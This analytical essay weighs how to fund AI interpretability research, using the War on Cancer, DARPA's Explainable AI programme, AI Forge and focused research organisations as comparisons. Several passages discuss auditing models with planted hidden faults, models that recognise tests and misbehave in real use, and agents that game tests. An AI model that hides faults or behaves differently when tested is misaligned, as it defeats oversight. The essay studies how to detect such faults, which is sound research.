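Gao does not expect to train a sparse version of a frontier model. He proposes building an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, and using the recurring patterns in it to make the next step easier. In the meantime, he thinks researchers might connect a sparse model to an existing one and explain a narrow part of its behaviour. He regards circuit tracing as another route to the same goal, one that gives up some rigour so that it can be used on frontier models.

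The first step looks feasible. Training GPT-1 took less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so an interpretable GPT-1 would take less computing than GPT-3 even if it needed a thousand times as much as the original. The fly maps are an encouraging precedent for reducing the human effort, since Rubin's 5,000 person-years fell to 44 once software did most of the tracing.

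However, tracing a neuron was a good task to automate because it has a right answer, and a person can look at the images to check whether the software has followed the same cell. An explanation of a circuit is harder to check, so software could produce thousands of plausible explanations faster than anyone could find the wrong ones. AI systems will help explain circuits only to the extent that people can test their explanations, for instance by altering the model and comparing the result with a prediction made beforehand.

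Explaining a model's behaviours separately also may not explain the model as a whole. If a model has 1,000 behaviours and each takes one day to explain, explaining them all would take about four and a half person-years. If researchers also have to check every pair of behaviours for interactions, at a day per pair, the total rises to almost 2,300 person-years. Most pairs will probably not interact, but researchers need a way to know which ones do. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether there might be a valid explanation for every small region of a model's inputs but no single explanation for all of them, and nobody in the comments answered.

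The commenter who thinks full understanding is unattainable also notes that when researchers disable one part of an ordinary language model, later parts sometimes compensate (self-repair), and that some attention heads make the correct answer less likely. An explanation can therefore pass a test in which researchers remove parts and still be wrong about what those parts do. Sejnowski made a similar point about spare circuits in the brain, and it applies better to language models than to the microprocessor.

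Even very small networks can be hard to explain. In January 2026 researchers released AlgZoo, a collection of models that nobody had interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, which is less than the number of transistors in the MOS 6502. A lack of computing power cannot be what holds researchers back with models this small, so they are a good place to test whether better methods help.

Gao's case justifies funding the GPT-1 step, but not assuming that later steps will follow. A funder should choose the test in advance and apply it to neurons picked at random from the whole model. Gao concedes that these are currently much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his group selected. If the random neurons become easier to interpret as the models grow, the programme is moving towards a full explanation. If only the selected circuits do, the funder is paying for a collection of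 well-understood examples, which may still be worth having at a much lower price.

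## Judging whether a field is ready for a mission: the War on Cancer

If Gao's interpretable models keep improving, someone will probably propose speeding up the work with a large budget, a central plan and a deadline. Anthropic's chief executive has already set a date for the field. The United States launched a mission of this kind against cancer in 1971. The historical record only partly supports the usual view of it as a warning against declaring war on a disease that nobody understood.

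### How cancer became a national mission

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist whose husband had died of cancer, had lobbied Congress for medical research since the 1940s. By 1969 research budgets were growing more slowly, and she wanted a programme like the one that had just put men on the moon. According to Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, her allies took out a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". It quoted Sidney Farber, a Boston cancer specialist, as saying "we are so close to a cure", and proposed conquering cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Both houses of Congress adopted this goal in a 1970 resolution, and no scientific body objected.

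Lasker also helped choose a Senate panel of 26 doctors, scientists, business people and union leaders. The panel asked for a cancer agency outside NIH, a comprehensive national plan, and a budget rising from $230 million in 1971 to as much as $1 billion in 1976. Only five members favoured a separate agency when the panel first discussed it. A few weeks later all of them did, although they had never consulted the heads of NIH.

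In January 1971 President Nixon called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*). The National Cancer Act, which he signed that December, was a compromise that kept the National Cancer Institute inside NIH but let its director send a budget request straight to the president. Congress authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, which Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) estimates at roughly $9 billion in 2016 money. The Act did not set the 1976 date, which came from the resolution and the advertisements.

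### What Farber and Spiegelman each had right

The panel's scientists made much more modest claims than its campaigners. In the scientific part of the panel's report, *National Program for the Conquest of Cancer* (1970), they listed chemicals and radiation as proven causes of human cancer, called cigarettes the major cause of lung cancer, and thought people could already prevent many cancers, perhaps most. About 100 viruses caused cancer in animals, but nobody had proved that any virus did so in people. Researchers disagreed about whether a cell's DNA had to change for the cell to become cancerous and whether the change was reversible.

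Farber did not think patients should have to wait for the answers. He told Congress that medicine was full of cures that doctors had used for years, decades or even centuries before anyone knew how they worked. His own work was an example. In the 1940s he noticed that folic acid, a vitamin, seemed to speed up leukaemia in children, so he tried drugs that block it. In 1948 he reported that ten of 16 children had improved, though only for a few months. He and Lasker then asked a senator for money to screen chemicals against cancer. Lasker recalled in an interview that they got about $2 million to start with in 1954 (Columbia University Libraries, 2006).

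In the best-known reply, Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared trying to cure cancer at that point to trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of motion, according to Time's *The Politics of Cancer*. Robert Marston, the director of NIH, raised a more practical objection at a Senate hearing in March 1971. When a senator asked whether a budget the size of the moon program's would have conquered cancer during the 1960s, Marston said it would not: "We would have chosen the wrong places to put the money 10 years ago."

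Farber and Spiegelman could both be right because cancer is nearly 100 different diseases. Farber was thinking of cancers for which doctors already had promising drugs. Doctors had no comparable drugs for most solid tumours that had spread, and nobody knew what a cure would have to target.

### Childhood leukaemia

Before doctors had drugs for acute leukaemia, half of the children who developed it died within about four months. By the early 1970s, Rettig reports, half of the children treated in many clinics were living three years or more. About 90% of children with the disease now survive for at least five years. This is the best evidence for Farber's argument, because doctors made much of the progress without knowing what causes the disease.

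They did know a good deal about how leukaemia cells respond to drugs. A child may have about 10¹² of these cells at diagnosis. A treatment that kills 99.9% of them leaves 10⁹, which is too few to see in an ordinary blood sample. The child seems well but relapses if treatment stops there. Experiments on mice had shown that a cure meant killing every leukaemia cell, so doctors learned to continue treatment long after the disease had apparently gone.

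Researchers combined drugs because some cancer cells resist a given drug. If one cell in a million resists a drug, about a million of the original 10¹² cells will survive it. Suppose a second drug works differently, and one cell in a million resists it. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, only about one cell in 10¹² resists both drugs.

Most of the drugs could not reach leukaemia cells in the fluid around the brain, so in the late 1960s Donald Pinkel's team in Memphis combined several drugs with radiation to the head and injections into the spinal fluid, followed by years of further treatment. About half of the children in one early trial survived long term.

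Researchers had found most of the drugs by screening compounds in animals. They could tell within weeks whether a new combination had put children into remission, and within a few years whether it had kept them alive. These quick, reliable results let them improve the treatment without being able to explain the disease. But Pinkel's trial began before the Act, so its success is evidence for the smaller screening and testing programme that Farber and Lasker had started, not for the War on Cancer.

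### The search for a human cancer virus

In 1964 the National Cancer Institute began a programme to search for viruses that cause leukaemia. It later expanded to other cancers and became the Special Virus Cancer Program, whose staff planned the search centrally and paid for much of it through contracts. If viruses caused common human cancers, vaccines might prevent them, as one already did for a virus-caused cancer in chickens. In 1970 researchers discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that some tumour viruses use to copy their genes into a cell's DNA. Researchers soon reported finding a similar enzyme in human leukaemia cells.

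The historian Scheffler (2013) questions the view that political enthusiasm simply went beyond the evidence. He writes that virus researchers in the late 1960s seemed to be on the verge of finding a human cancer virus. His correction is fair, because the planners had a reasonable hypothesis, even though it turned out to be wrong for most common cancers.

The programme's management made a wrong hypothesis harder to drop. In *Special Virus Cancer Program* (*Science*, December 1971), a critic described a "stampede in which everyone rushes lemming-like in the same direction". Almost all the outside scientists interviewed asked to remain anonymous, many because they feared losing their funding. According to an interview with Scheffler on the Cancer History Project website, the Act gave the institute more power to fund virus research even though it still had many critics.

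Some teams did change course when the results were negative. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir of one of the programme's scientists, describes a survey of cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, which cause tumours in newborn hamsters. The researchers found no link and switched to retroviruses with the programme's support. The Cancer Letter (1979) reported that the institute was phasing out its basic-research contracts and that the scientists who held them would have to compete for ordinary grants.

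The most important discovery to come out of this field was one nobody had planned. Rous sarcoma virus causes tumours in chickens by means of a single gene, called SRC. In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt tested where the gene came from:

1. They made radioactive DNA copies of the virus's genes.
2. They removed every copy that also matched a mutant virus lacking SRC, which left DNA that would stick only to that gene.
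3. They mixed this DNA with DNA from healthy birds, and it stuck there too.

So the virus had picked up SRC from a bird. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* recounts that Bishop and Varmus received the Nobel Prize for this discovery in 1989. Later research showed that mutations can turn normal genes of this kind into cancer genes without any virus, which helped to settle the dispute about DNA. Researchers also found the gene ABL through similar viruses. ABL is half of the fused gene that causes the leukaemia imatinib treats.

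Research on tumour viruses had many other uses. *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* lists the discovery of RNA splicing, a step in how cells read their genes, and of the protein p53, which researchers later found to be defective in about half of human cancers. Knowledge of reverse transcriptase helped researchers identify HIV and develop drugs against it, according to *Retroviral Antisense Transcripts and Genes*. Researchers also found some viruses that cause cancer in humans. The most important are the papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer. Harald zur Hausen's group identified them in Germany, outside the American programme.

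These discoveries are a good argument for having funded the biology of tumour viruses, but a weaker one for a mission, because ordinary grants might have produced them too. One clear advantage of the contracts was that they paid for large supplies of viruses, enzymes and other materials that individual laboratories could not easily make. Many researchers outside the programme used these materials.

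### What happened to the death rate

About a decade after the Act, members of the U.S. Congress were told at a hearing that cancer was killing 405,000 Americans a year. In 1969 it had killed 323,000. The population had grown and aged, so a fair comparison has to use age-adjusted death rates. John Bailar and Elaine Smith reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986 that the age-adjusted rate had risen by about 9% between 1962 and 1982. They called 35 years of effort, mostly on treatment, "a qualified failure" and recommended a shift towards prevention.

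Survival rates had improved over the same period, but Bailar and Smith had good reason to prefer the death rate. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70. He will not count as a five-year survivor if doctors find the cancer when he is 67, but he will if a screening test finds it when he is 64, even though he still dies at 70.

The death rate peaked soon afterwards, in 1991, and was about 34% lower by 2022, according to the American Cancer Society's estimate. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that the age-adjusted death rate from lung cancer among men fell by an average of 4.4% a year between 2012 and 2024, which amounts to a drop of about 40%. Men's death rate from colorectal cancer fell by only 1.2% a year, more slowly than in the previous decade.

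In 2024 Katrina Goddard and colleagues estimated what had prevented deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020.

| | Deaths prevented | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less smoking | 3.45 million | 58% |
| Screening, including removal of precancerous growths | About 1.3 million | 22% |
| Better treatment | About 1.2 million | 20% |
| Total | 5.94 million | 100% |

These model estimates leave out childhood leukaemia and other cancers for which treatment mattered most. Even so, over half of the benefit came from acting on a cause that the panel had described in 1970. One panel member, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, argued at the time that prevention was a more promising target than a cure, according to the Palo Alto Times article *Stanford geneticist urges research* (1971). Bailar and Smith were therefore right about prevention, although they wrote too early to count most of its effect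 on lung cancer.

### Whether the mission came too early

*The molecular understanding of cancer* (Pierotti, 2017) gives the usual explanation that the campaign failed because knowledge of the disease was still very limited. Limited knowledge clearly explains why the promise to conquer cancer by 1976 failed. Rettig wrote that by 1977 the government was funding cancer research at four times the previous scale. It is much less clear that this extra money came too early, since some of it went to the basic research that was missing. A long-term funding increase without the deadline would probably have produced most of the same knowledge with fewer broken promises, though Congress might not have paid for it.

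The missions that Nixon used as models started from a very different position. Physicists had explained nuclear fission by early 1939, three years before the Manhattan Project began. The project still met a serious surprise in 1944, when measurements showed that one bomb design would not work with plutonium, but its physicists understood why and could switch to another. NASA's engineers could calculate how much fuel a moon rocket needed before they built it:

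change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A spacecraft needs about 3.1 km/s of extra speed to leave Earth orbit for the moon. With an exhaust speed of 4.1 km/s, fuel has to make up about 53% of its starting mass. Nobody could do a calculation like this for a cure for lung cancer. *The evolution of cancer research* makes the same contrast between applying existing technology to a limited goal and having to develop the understanding first.

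Four questions separate these cases fairly well.

| | Apollo, 1961 | Most cancers, 1971 | Childhood leukaemia, 1960s | Interpretability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure success? | Yes, at each test flight | Yes, but slowly | Yes, within weeks to a few years | Mainly for known or planted problems |
| Do they know the main causes? | Yes | Some, such as smoking | No | For a few behaviours |
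| Is the obstacle engineering or ignorance? | Engineering | Ignorance | Mostly finding doses and combinations | Mostly ignorance |
| Can money buy speed? | Yes | Partly | Yes, through more drugs and trials | For experiments, but perhaps not for theory |

The childhood leukaemia column is the most informative, because doctors made great progress without knowing the cause. A mission can apparently succeed without an explanation if people can try many things and quickly find out which work. Without either an explanation or quick testing, more money mostly pays for more guesses. Smoking is hard to fit to the third question, because the obstacle was getting people to stop despite the tobacco industry's resistance, and a larger laboratory budget would not have helped much with that.

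The columns also show that readiness can vary a lot within a field. In 1971 the United States could have set firm targets for childhood leukaemia and smoking while funding research on other cancers without a deadline.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to an MRI scanner that would check a model for dishonesty, power-seeking and other faults. Developers would scan the model again after trying to correct them.

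In the same essay, Amodei more cautiously says he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035. This forecast is compatible with the 2027 goal if that goal is an intermediate step. But he also expects extremely capable systems as early as 2026 or 2027, so the 2027 goal seems to reflect when people will need the tool more than when researchers are likely to have it.

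Amodei's evidence for rapid progress included an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and four others tried to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth could not examine the model's internals or training data. Amodei also acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cover about 3% at best.

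In October 2026 the public evidence still falls well short of the goal. Even with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's auditors usually missed a single planted motivation when they could not see the training data. Steering helped Anthropic's auditors learn something important about Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they already knew to look for signs that the model recognized tests. On a strict reading of the goal, Anthropic seems unlikely to meet it by the end of 2027.

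On a loose reading of its goal, Anthropic could announce success at almost any time, because there is no agreed list of model problems. A team would need to define "most" and "reliably" before running the test. For example, outsiders could build 40 models, each with a different hidden problem. Auditors would have to find at least 26 to be reasonably confident that their true detection rate for problems of this kind is above half.

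They would also have to check models without a problem. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and a tool catches 60% of the faulty models but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. About three out of four alarms are false, even though the tool catches most of the faulty models.

In 1970 the Senate panel described a promising new blood test for a protein called CEA, which was present in patients with colon cancer and disappeared after successful treatment. But many people with early tumours turned out to have normal CEA levels, and smoking or an inflamed bowel can raise them. Doctors now use the test mainly to monitor patients they have already diagnosed, not to screen healthy people. A tool that recognises planted faults could be similarly unreliable on faults that arise during ordinary training.

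Money could speed up some of this work. Outside teams could build many more test models, and automated auditors could run thousands of attempts on them. That part of the goal resembles the leukaemia trials and would suit a mission. A larger budget seems less likely to quickly settle whether features are the right units or how a hidden goal appears inside a network.

### Signs that a mission started too soon

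Marston's answer to the Senate suggests that, before committing the money, planners could ask what a crash programme would have funded a few years earlier and whether they would still approve. In early 2024 an interpretability mission would probably have paid for ever larger sparse autoencoders. A year later the DeepMind team made research on improving them a lower priority. If the best way to spend a large budget changes that quickly, it is too early to commit ten years of funding to one method.

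A deadline set for reasons outside the research is another warning sign. The 1976 target marked a national anniversary and was not based on an estimate of the work. Urgency may still justify a deadline, as it did in wartime, but planners then need a second plan in case the deadline passes without a result. Developers deciding whether to release a model should not assume that an AI scanner will exist.

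Other signs appear only after funding begins. Leaders may report activity, such as contracts signed or features found, because they have little progress toward the goal to report. They may also switch to an easier measure of success. Critics may ask for anonymity or protest publicly, as neuroscientists did within a year of the Human Brain Project's launch. A programme whose best results are all by-products may be doing excellent science, but it is no longer really a mission. Its managers should drop the deadline and open the funding to competing ideas. The National Cancer Institute began doing this with its virus contracts in the late 1970s, about 15 years after the programme started.

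## Setting up a time-limited programme: ARPA agencies and focused research organisations

A funder who thinks part of interpretability is ready for a mission can choose a smaller format than the War on Cancer, one that the US government often uses. One person runs a programme with a technical goal for a few years, pays several teams to work on it, and then closes it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 as ARPA, is the model for similar agencies in energy, health and intelligence. DARPA has already run a four-year programme on explaining AI systems, which is a direct precedent.

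### From a manager's idea to a final test

DARPA hires programme managers from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years. A typical programme goes through these steps:

1. The manager talks to researchers and picks a technical goal that nobody can reach yet but that might be reachable within a few years.
2. The manager defends the idea by answering eight questions from George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. As DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* sets them out, they cover the aim in plain words, the limits of current practice, what is new, who would benefit, the risks, the cost, the duration, and the mid-term and final "exams".
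3. DARPA publishes a call for proposals. Experts comment on them, and the manager recommends several teams with different approaches.
4. The teams work in phases, with milestones. The manager can cut off a team that falls behind, give more money to one that is doing well, or change the plan.
5. The programme ends on schedule. Teams that want to continue have to find a company, a military service or another funder.

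A current example is DARPA's CLARA programme, which started in 2026 and aims to combine machine learning with logical proofs that people can follow. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a first phase of theory and early experiments, followed by a second that extends the approach to more kinds of AI. DARPA ties payments to milestones such as demonstrations and reports.

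The manager has much more power than an official at an ordinary science agency. According to IFP's *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022), the former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar thinks this is a big part of why the model works, because the person who designs the research also controls the money.

### When the model fits, and how well it works

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on a technology at an early stage, in a field where good ideas have trouble reaching the people who could use them. They describe the early stage with an S-curve, which plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology matures. In the first slow phase, a few million dollars of research may show whether fast progress will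 follow, and companies usually pay for the fast phase themselves.

Interpretability clearly has a mission and is probably at an early stage. It is less clear whether it meets the third condition, because researchers publish most of their methods openly and the largest AI companies employ many of them. The main obstacle is that university researchers can rarely examine the internals of a frontier model, and a programme that only funded them would not solve this.

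The best evidence on results comes from ARPA-E, the energy agency that Congress created in 2007. It funded 37 of the roughly 3,700 short proposals submitted to its first open call. With such strict selection, the chosen applicants would probably have done better than the rejected ones even without the money. In 2020, Anna Goldstein and colleagues therefore compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with three groups: rejected applicants, start-ups in a related government programme, and other clean-technology start-ups. The ARPA-E start-ups patented more than every comparison group, and about twice as much as other clean-technology start-ups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups.

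This suggests that ARPA-E helped companies invent things but not sell them. The comparison with rejected applicants is still doubtful, because the agency did not reject them at random. The sample is also small. If ten of 25 start-ups succeed, the true success rate could be from about 21% to 61%.

A better method is to compare applicants just above and just below a cut-off score. Sabrina Howell did this for the US Department of Energy's grants to small businesses and found that an early grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. This method would be hard to use at ARPA-E, because programme directors do not simply follow the reviewers' ranking. Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that directors prefer proposals on which reviewers disagree, especially if at least one reviewer is enthusiastic. That discretion may be the model's main advantage for unusual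 ideas, but it means no clear cut-off score separates winners from near misses. A funder who wants to learn from a new programme could let the manager choose the best proposals and then draw lots among those that seem about equally good.

Supporters of the model more often cite ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. It is weak evidence by itself because people remember it because it succeeded. DARPA runs roughly 250 programmes at a time. If each lasts four years, that makes about 1,250 programmes in 20 years, and a dozen world-changing successes would be only 1% of them, though that might still be an excellent use of money. ARPA's computing office in the 1960s also gave a few university groups large, flexible grants, which is closer to the Hughes institute's patient funding than to a system of quarterly milestones. Donald Davies in Britain had also independently worked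 out packet switching, the technique behind ARPANET.

Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping to develop machine intelligence that could drive a vehicle or assist a fighter pilot. The programme advanced computer hardware but did not produce the machine intelligence.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA designed its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The goal was to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. The programme's first manager, David Gunning, listed questions a user might ask a system, such as when it fails and how to correct an error (Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*).

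In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha divide the work into building models that are easier to explain, designing ways to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams worked on the models and their presentation, another team worked on the psychology, and the US Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. The call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, offered teams two kinds of problem: classifying events in a mixture of media, or training an autonomous system to carry out simulated missions.

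In the user studies, people did a task with help from an AI system, and researchers compared those who saw explanations with those who did not. The researchers measured whether participants were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, did the task better, and trusted the system when they should. About 12,700 people took part, roughly 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision and the rest unsupervised, for example through an online work platform.

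People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and complicated explanations could make it worse. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. The teams found no single kind of explanation that suited every user and task.

The preference for explanations is the least useful of these findings for safety. In a separate 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can also help a user without describing what the network does. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular heat maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network, barely changed when the researchers replaced the network's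 weights with random numbers. This is easy to miss in a user study because participants judge the heat map, not the network.

The programme's test problems also became outdated quickly. DARPA had chosen them before large language models existed. In 2017, the programme's first year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by 2021 large language models were becoming the systems that most needed explaining.

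Later researchers kept using some of the programme's questionnaires for measuring trust and satisfaction, and DARPA released a software toolkit. The programme's closest link to mechanistic interpretability is David Bau's work, which it partly funded. Bau and colleagues found units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees, and switching those units off removed trees from the pictures. Bau now leads a public interpretability facility. The programme is a precedent for paying competing teams and testing their explanations on people. It also shows that a planner should expect to replace the test problems halfway through.

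### What followed the 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. This led to AI Forge, whose organisers published a list of research challenges, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), in June 2026 after a workshop with eight frontier AI companies that January.

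The interpretability part of the list has five challenges:

1. Use causal methods to predict how a model will behave under stress.
2. Find the cause of failures that emerge over many steps, without access to the model's internals.
3. Automate explanations and keep verifying them.
4. Trace the plans, tools and memory of AI agents.
5. Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research.

Only some of this requires looking inside a network, and the last challenge is mostly about checking AI-generated science. The report does address a weakness of the earlier programme by warning that automated explanations may be fluent but "unfaithful", and that people may then trust them too much. It also calls for tests that estimate the risk of rare, catastrophic failures, since capable agents can learn to recognise ordinary tests and game them.

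AI Forge gives a single manager less power than DARPA programmes usually do. According to GovSignals, university teams present on a Pitch Day, a Governing Council chooses among them, and the nonprofit Riverside Research handles the contracts. The selected teams demonstrate their results to the council after 12 months. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* reproduces a letter in which Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, puts the size of a project at $750,000 to $3 million or more.

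The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* lists $40 million next to the programme's name. If that is the whole budget and interpretability gets a third, that share would pay for between four and 17 projects. In October 2026, the programme's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, reported nearly 130 responses to its request for information but listed no awards. The Action Plan has therefore led to a programme, but not yet to any published results.

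Giving universities access to frontier models and computing power is the most valuable part of the plan, because it addresses the obstacle that money alone does not. The 12-month limit is harder to defend. It suits a team adapting an existing method, but a team looking for a new theory would have to start writing its final presentation before it had learned much.

### Focused research organisations

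Some useful projects fit neither a university laboratory nor a DARPA contract. In *Nature* in 2022, Adam Marblestone and colleagues proposed focused research organisations for them. Such an organisation is a nonprofit start-up with a full-time team, a single technical goal and a limited life, typically about five years and tens of millions of dollars. They had in mind projects that meet four conditions:

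- The result is a public good, such as a dataset or tool that anyone can use.
- The work is too large, or needs too much coordinated engineering, for one academic laboratory.
- Investors are unlikely to pay for it, because nobody could charge enough for the result.
- The team can finish, so that people can tell when to close the organisation.

Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up focused research organisations. One of them, E11 Bio, is developing a cheaper way to map brains. In 2025 it reported that it could mark neurons with combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes that help software detect when it has joined pieces of two different cells. Another, the Lean FRO, develops software that checks mathematical proofs. AI companies now use this software to train and test their systems. Quantum Zeitgeist's *$1.5B NSF X-Labs Fund Agile, High-Stakes Research for 10 Years*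 also lists a project on an ultrasound-based link between brains and computers and another on measuring how much carbon dioxide the sea removes.

These results are promising, but they are weak evidence for the FRO format itself. Lean existed for about ten years before the Lean FRO did, so the FRO deserves credit only for what it added. Most other FROs are still too young to judge, and nobody has compared them with similar teams funded by ordinary grants.

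Much interpretability research fails the third condition. Goodfire, the start-up where Nick Cammarata works, raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) (the headline gives a lower figure than the text). A funder should therefore be sceptical of a nonprofit that wants to build general tools for debugging models. A complete explanation of how networks compute fails the fourth condition, because nobody knows when it would be finished.

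A public collection of several hundred models with known, documented faults would pass all four. It needs engineers more than new ideas, few students could write a thesis about it, and every auditing team could use it. The public part would lose value once developers began to train on it, so the organisation would have to keep some models secret and run tests on request. The organisation would then be partly a testing service, and somebody would have to fund that service after the organisation closed.

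The US government has adopted much of this format. NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent teams that receive money as they reach milestones. Adam Russell, who runs them, told Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding* that he wanted to bet on teams instead of projects. Each lab starts with a trial phase of about nine months, during which it must make some technical progress. By December 2026 NSF had announced five topics, including scientific instruments, quantum systems and computing near its physical limits, but none on interpretability. It asked for suggestions for further topics in September, which gave researchers a chance to propose interpretability.

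NSF's most direct contribution to interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads at Northeastern University with a $9 million grant. The facility keeps large open models running on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, such as replacing one set of activations with another, and the facility runs it on the model and returns the requested numbers. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described the facility and its software in a 2025 conference paper. This helps researchers who cannot afford to run such models themselves, but it does not let them examine closed models such as Claude. NSF has also put $75 million, and NVIDIA $77 million, into open AI models for science, in a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. These models should help interpretability researchers too, because with a fully open model they can trace a behaviour back to the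 training data.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also gives programme directors a lot of freedom, but its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out instead to use mathematical models and proofs to limit what an AI system can do. If that works, users will need to know less about what happens inside the network, so the programme is more an alternative to interpretability than a source of funding for it.

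### The Heilmeier questions for one interpretability project

Anthropic's steering experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not establish how much misbehaviour the auditors had missed. A programme manager could turn this question into a two-year project. The answers below are invented, but they are about as detailed as a manager would need.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the aim? | To estimate how often a model would misbehave in real use when it behaves well in tests because it recognises them |
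| How do people do it now? | They steer the model with a few directions, or make the tests more realistic, and cannot tell how much they miss |
| What is new? | Teams practise on models whose true rate of misbehaviour an independent evaluator knows |
| Who cares? | Developers deciding on a release, and the outside bodies that check them |
| What are the risks? | Planted faults may differ from natural ones, and steering may itself cause misbehaviour |
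| What will it cost? | About $19 million |
| How long will it take? | 24 months |
| What are the exams? | Blind tests at 12 and 24 months |

The budget is based on $400,000 per person per year, including overheads. Four teams of five people cost $8 million in the first year. The manager then drops two teams, so the second year costs $4 million. An evaluator with four staff adds $3.2 million over the two years, and computing adds $4 million. An AI Forge award of $3 million would pay for one of these teams for one year, but not for the competition or the second exam.

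For the mid-term exam, the evaluator prepares 60 versions of one open model. Half are sound, and the other half behave well in obvious tests but misbehave in 5–40% of realistic conversations. The teams receive all 60 without labels and estimate how often each one misbehaves in realistic conversations. To pass, a team must give estimates above 2% for no more than three of the 30 sound models, and its median error on the faulty models must be below ten percentage points. It must also beat a black-box team, which uses more realistic tests but can't examine the models' internals, because otherwise there is no reason to pay for examining them.

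The number of sound models affects how reliably the test rejects poor methods. If the test uses ten sound models and allows one false alarm, a method that wrongly flags 30% of sound models would still pass about 15% of the time. With 30 sound models and three false alarms allowed, that method would pass only about 1% of the time, while a good method that wrongly flags 5% would pass 94% of the time.

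The final exam uses 60 models from other families, in which the evaluator has planted the faults by methods the teams have not seen. The teams also write down a prediction for a new commercial model before its release, and the developer later compares the prediction with a sample of real conversations.

The comparison with real conversations works for common, visible misbehaviour, but a modest sample would probably miss a harmful act that occurs once in a million conversations. Success on planted faults also does not establish that a method would find a natural fault that the model is hiding. A manager should include both limits in the answer about risks.

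Theoretical projects get stuck earlier in the Heilmeier questions. A team that wants to find the units in which networks compute can explain its aim and who would benefit. But it can't describe the final exam without knowing roughly what the right answer looks like, and it can only guess how long the work will take. Ngo worries about such cases. A funder who insists on all eight answers will reject the proposal or, worse, teach the team to invent answers. It would be better to fund this research through long appointments and keep the Heilmeier questions for projects with a test they could fail.

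### When a milestone stops tracking the goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Milestones have the same problem. Suppose a team's score is

s = q + e

where q is its real progress and e is everything else that raises the score, such as luck or a trick that works only on the exam. Measure all three relative to the average team, and assume that q and e are independent and follow bell curves. A team with score s can then expect to have made real progress of

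s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

where Var stands for the variance, or spread, across teams. If the two variances are equal, a lead of ten points on the exam corresponds to a real lead of five. If some teams learn to exploit the exam and Var(e) triples, the same lead corresponds to only 2.5. Cancellation makes this more likely, because a team that will lose its funding after a bad score has a strong reason to look for tricks.

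In the example, the easiest trick would be to detect the evaluator's training instead of the model's recognition of tests. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its activations, which appear even while the model reads the first few words of unrelated text. A team could use these traces to pick out the altered models without learning anything about how a model recognises tests. The evaluator should therefore give the sound models some harmless extra training too, so that every model carries traces of extra training.

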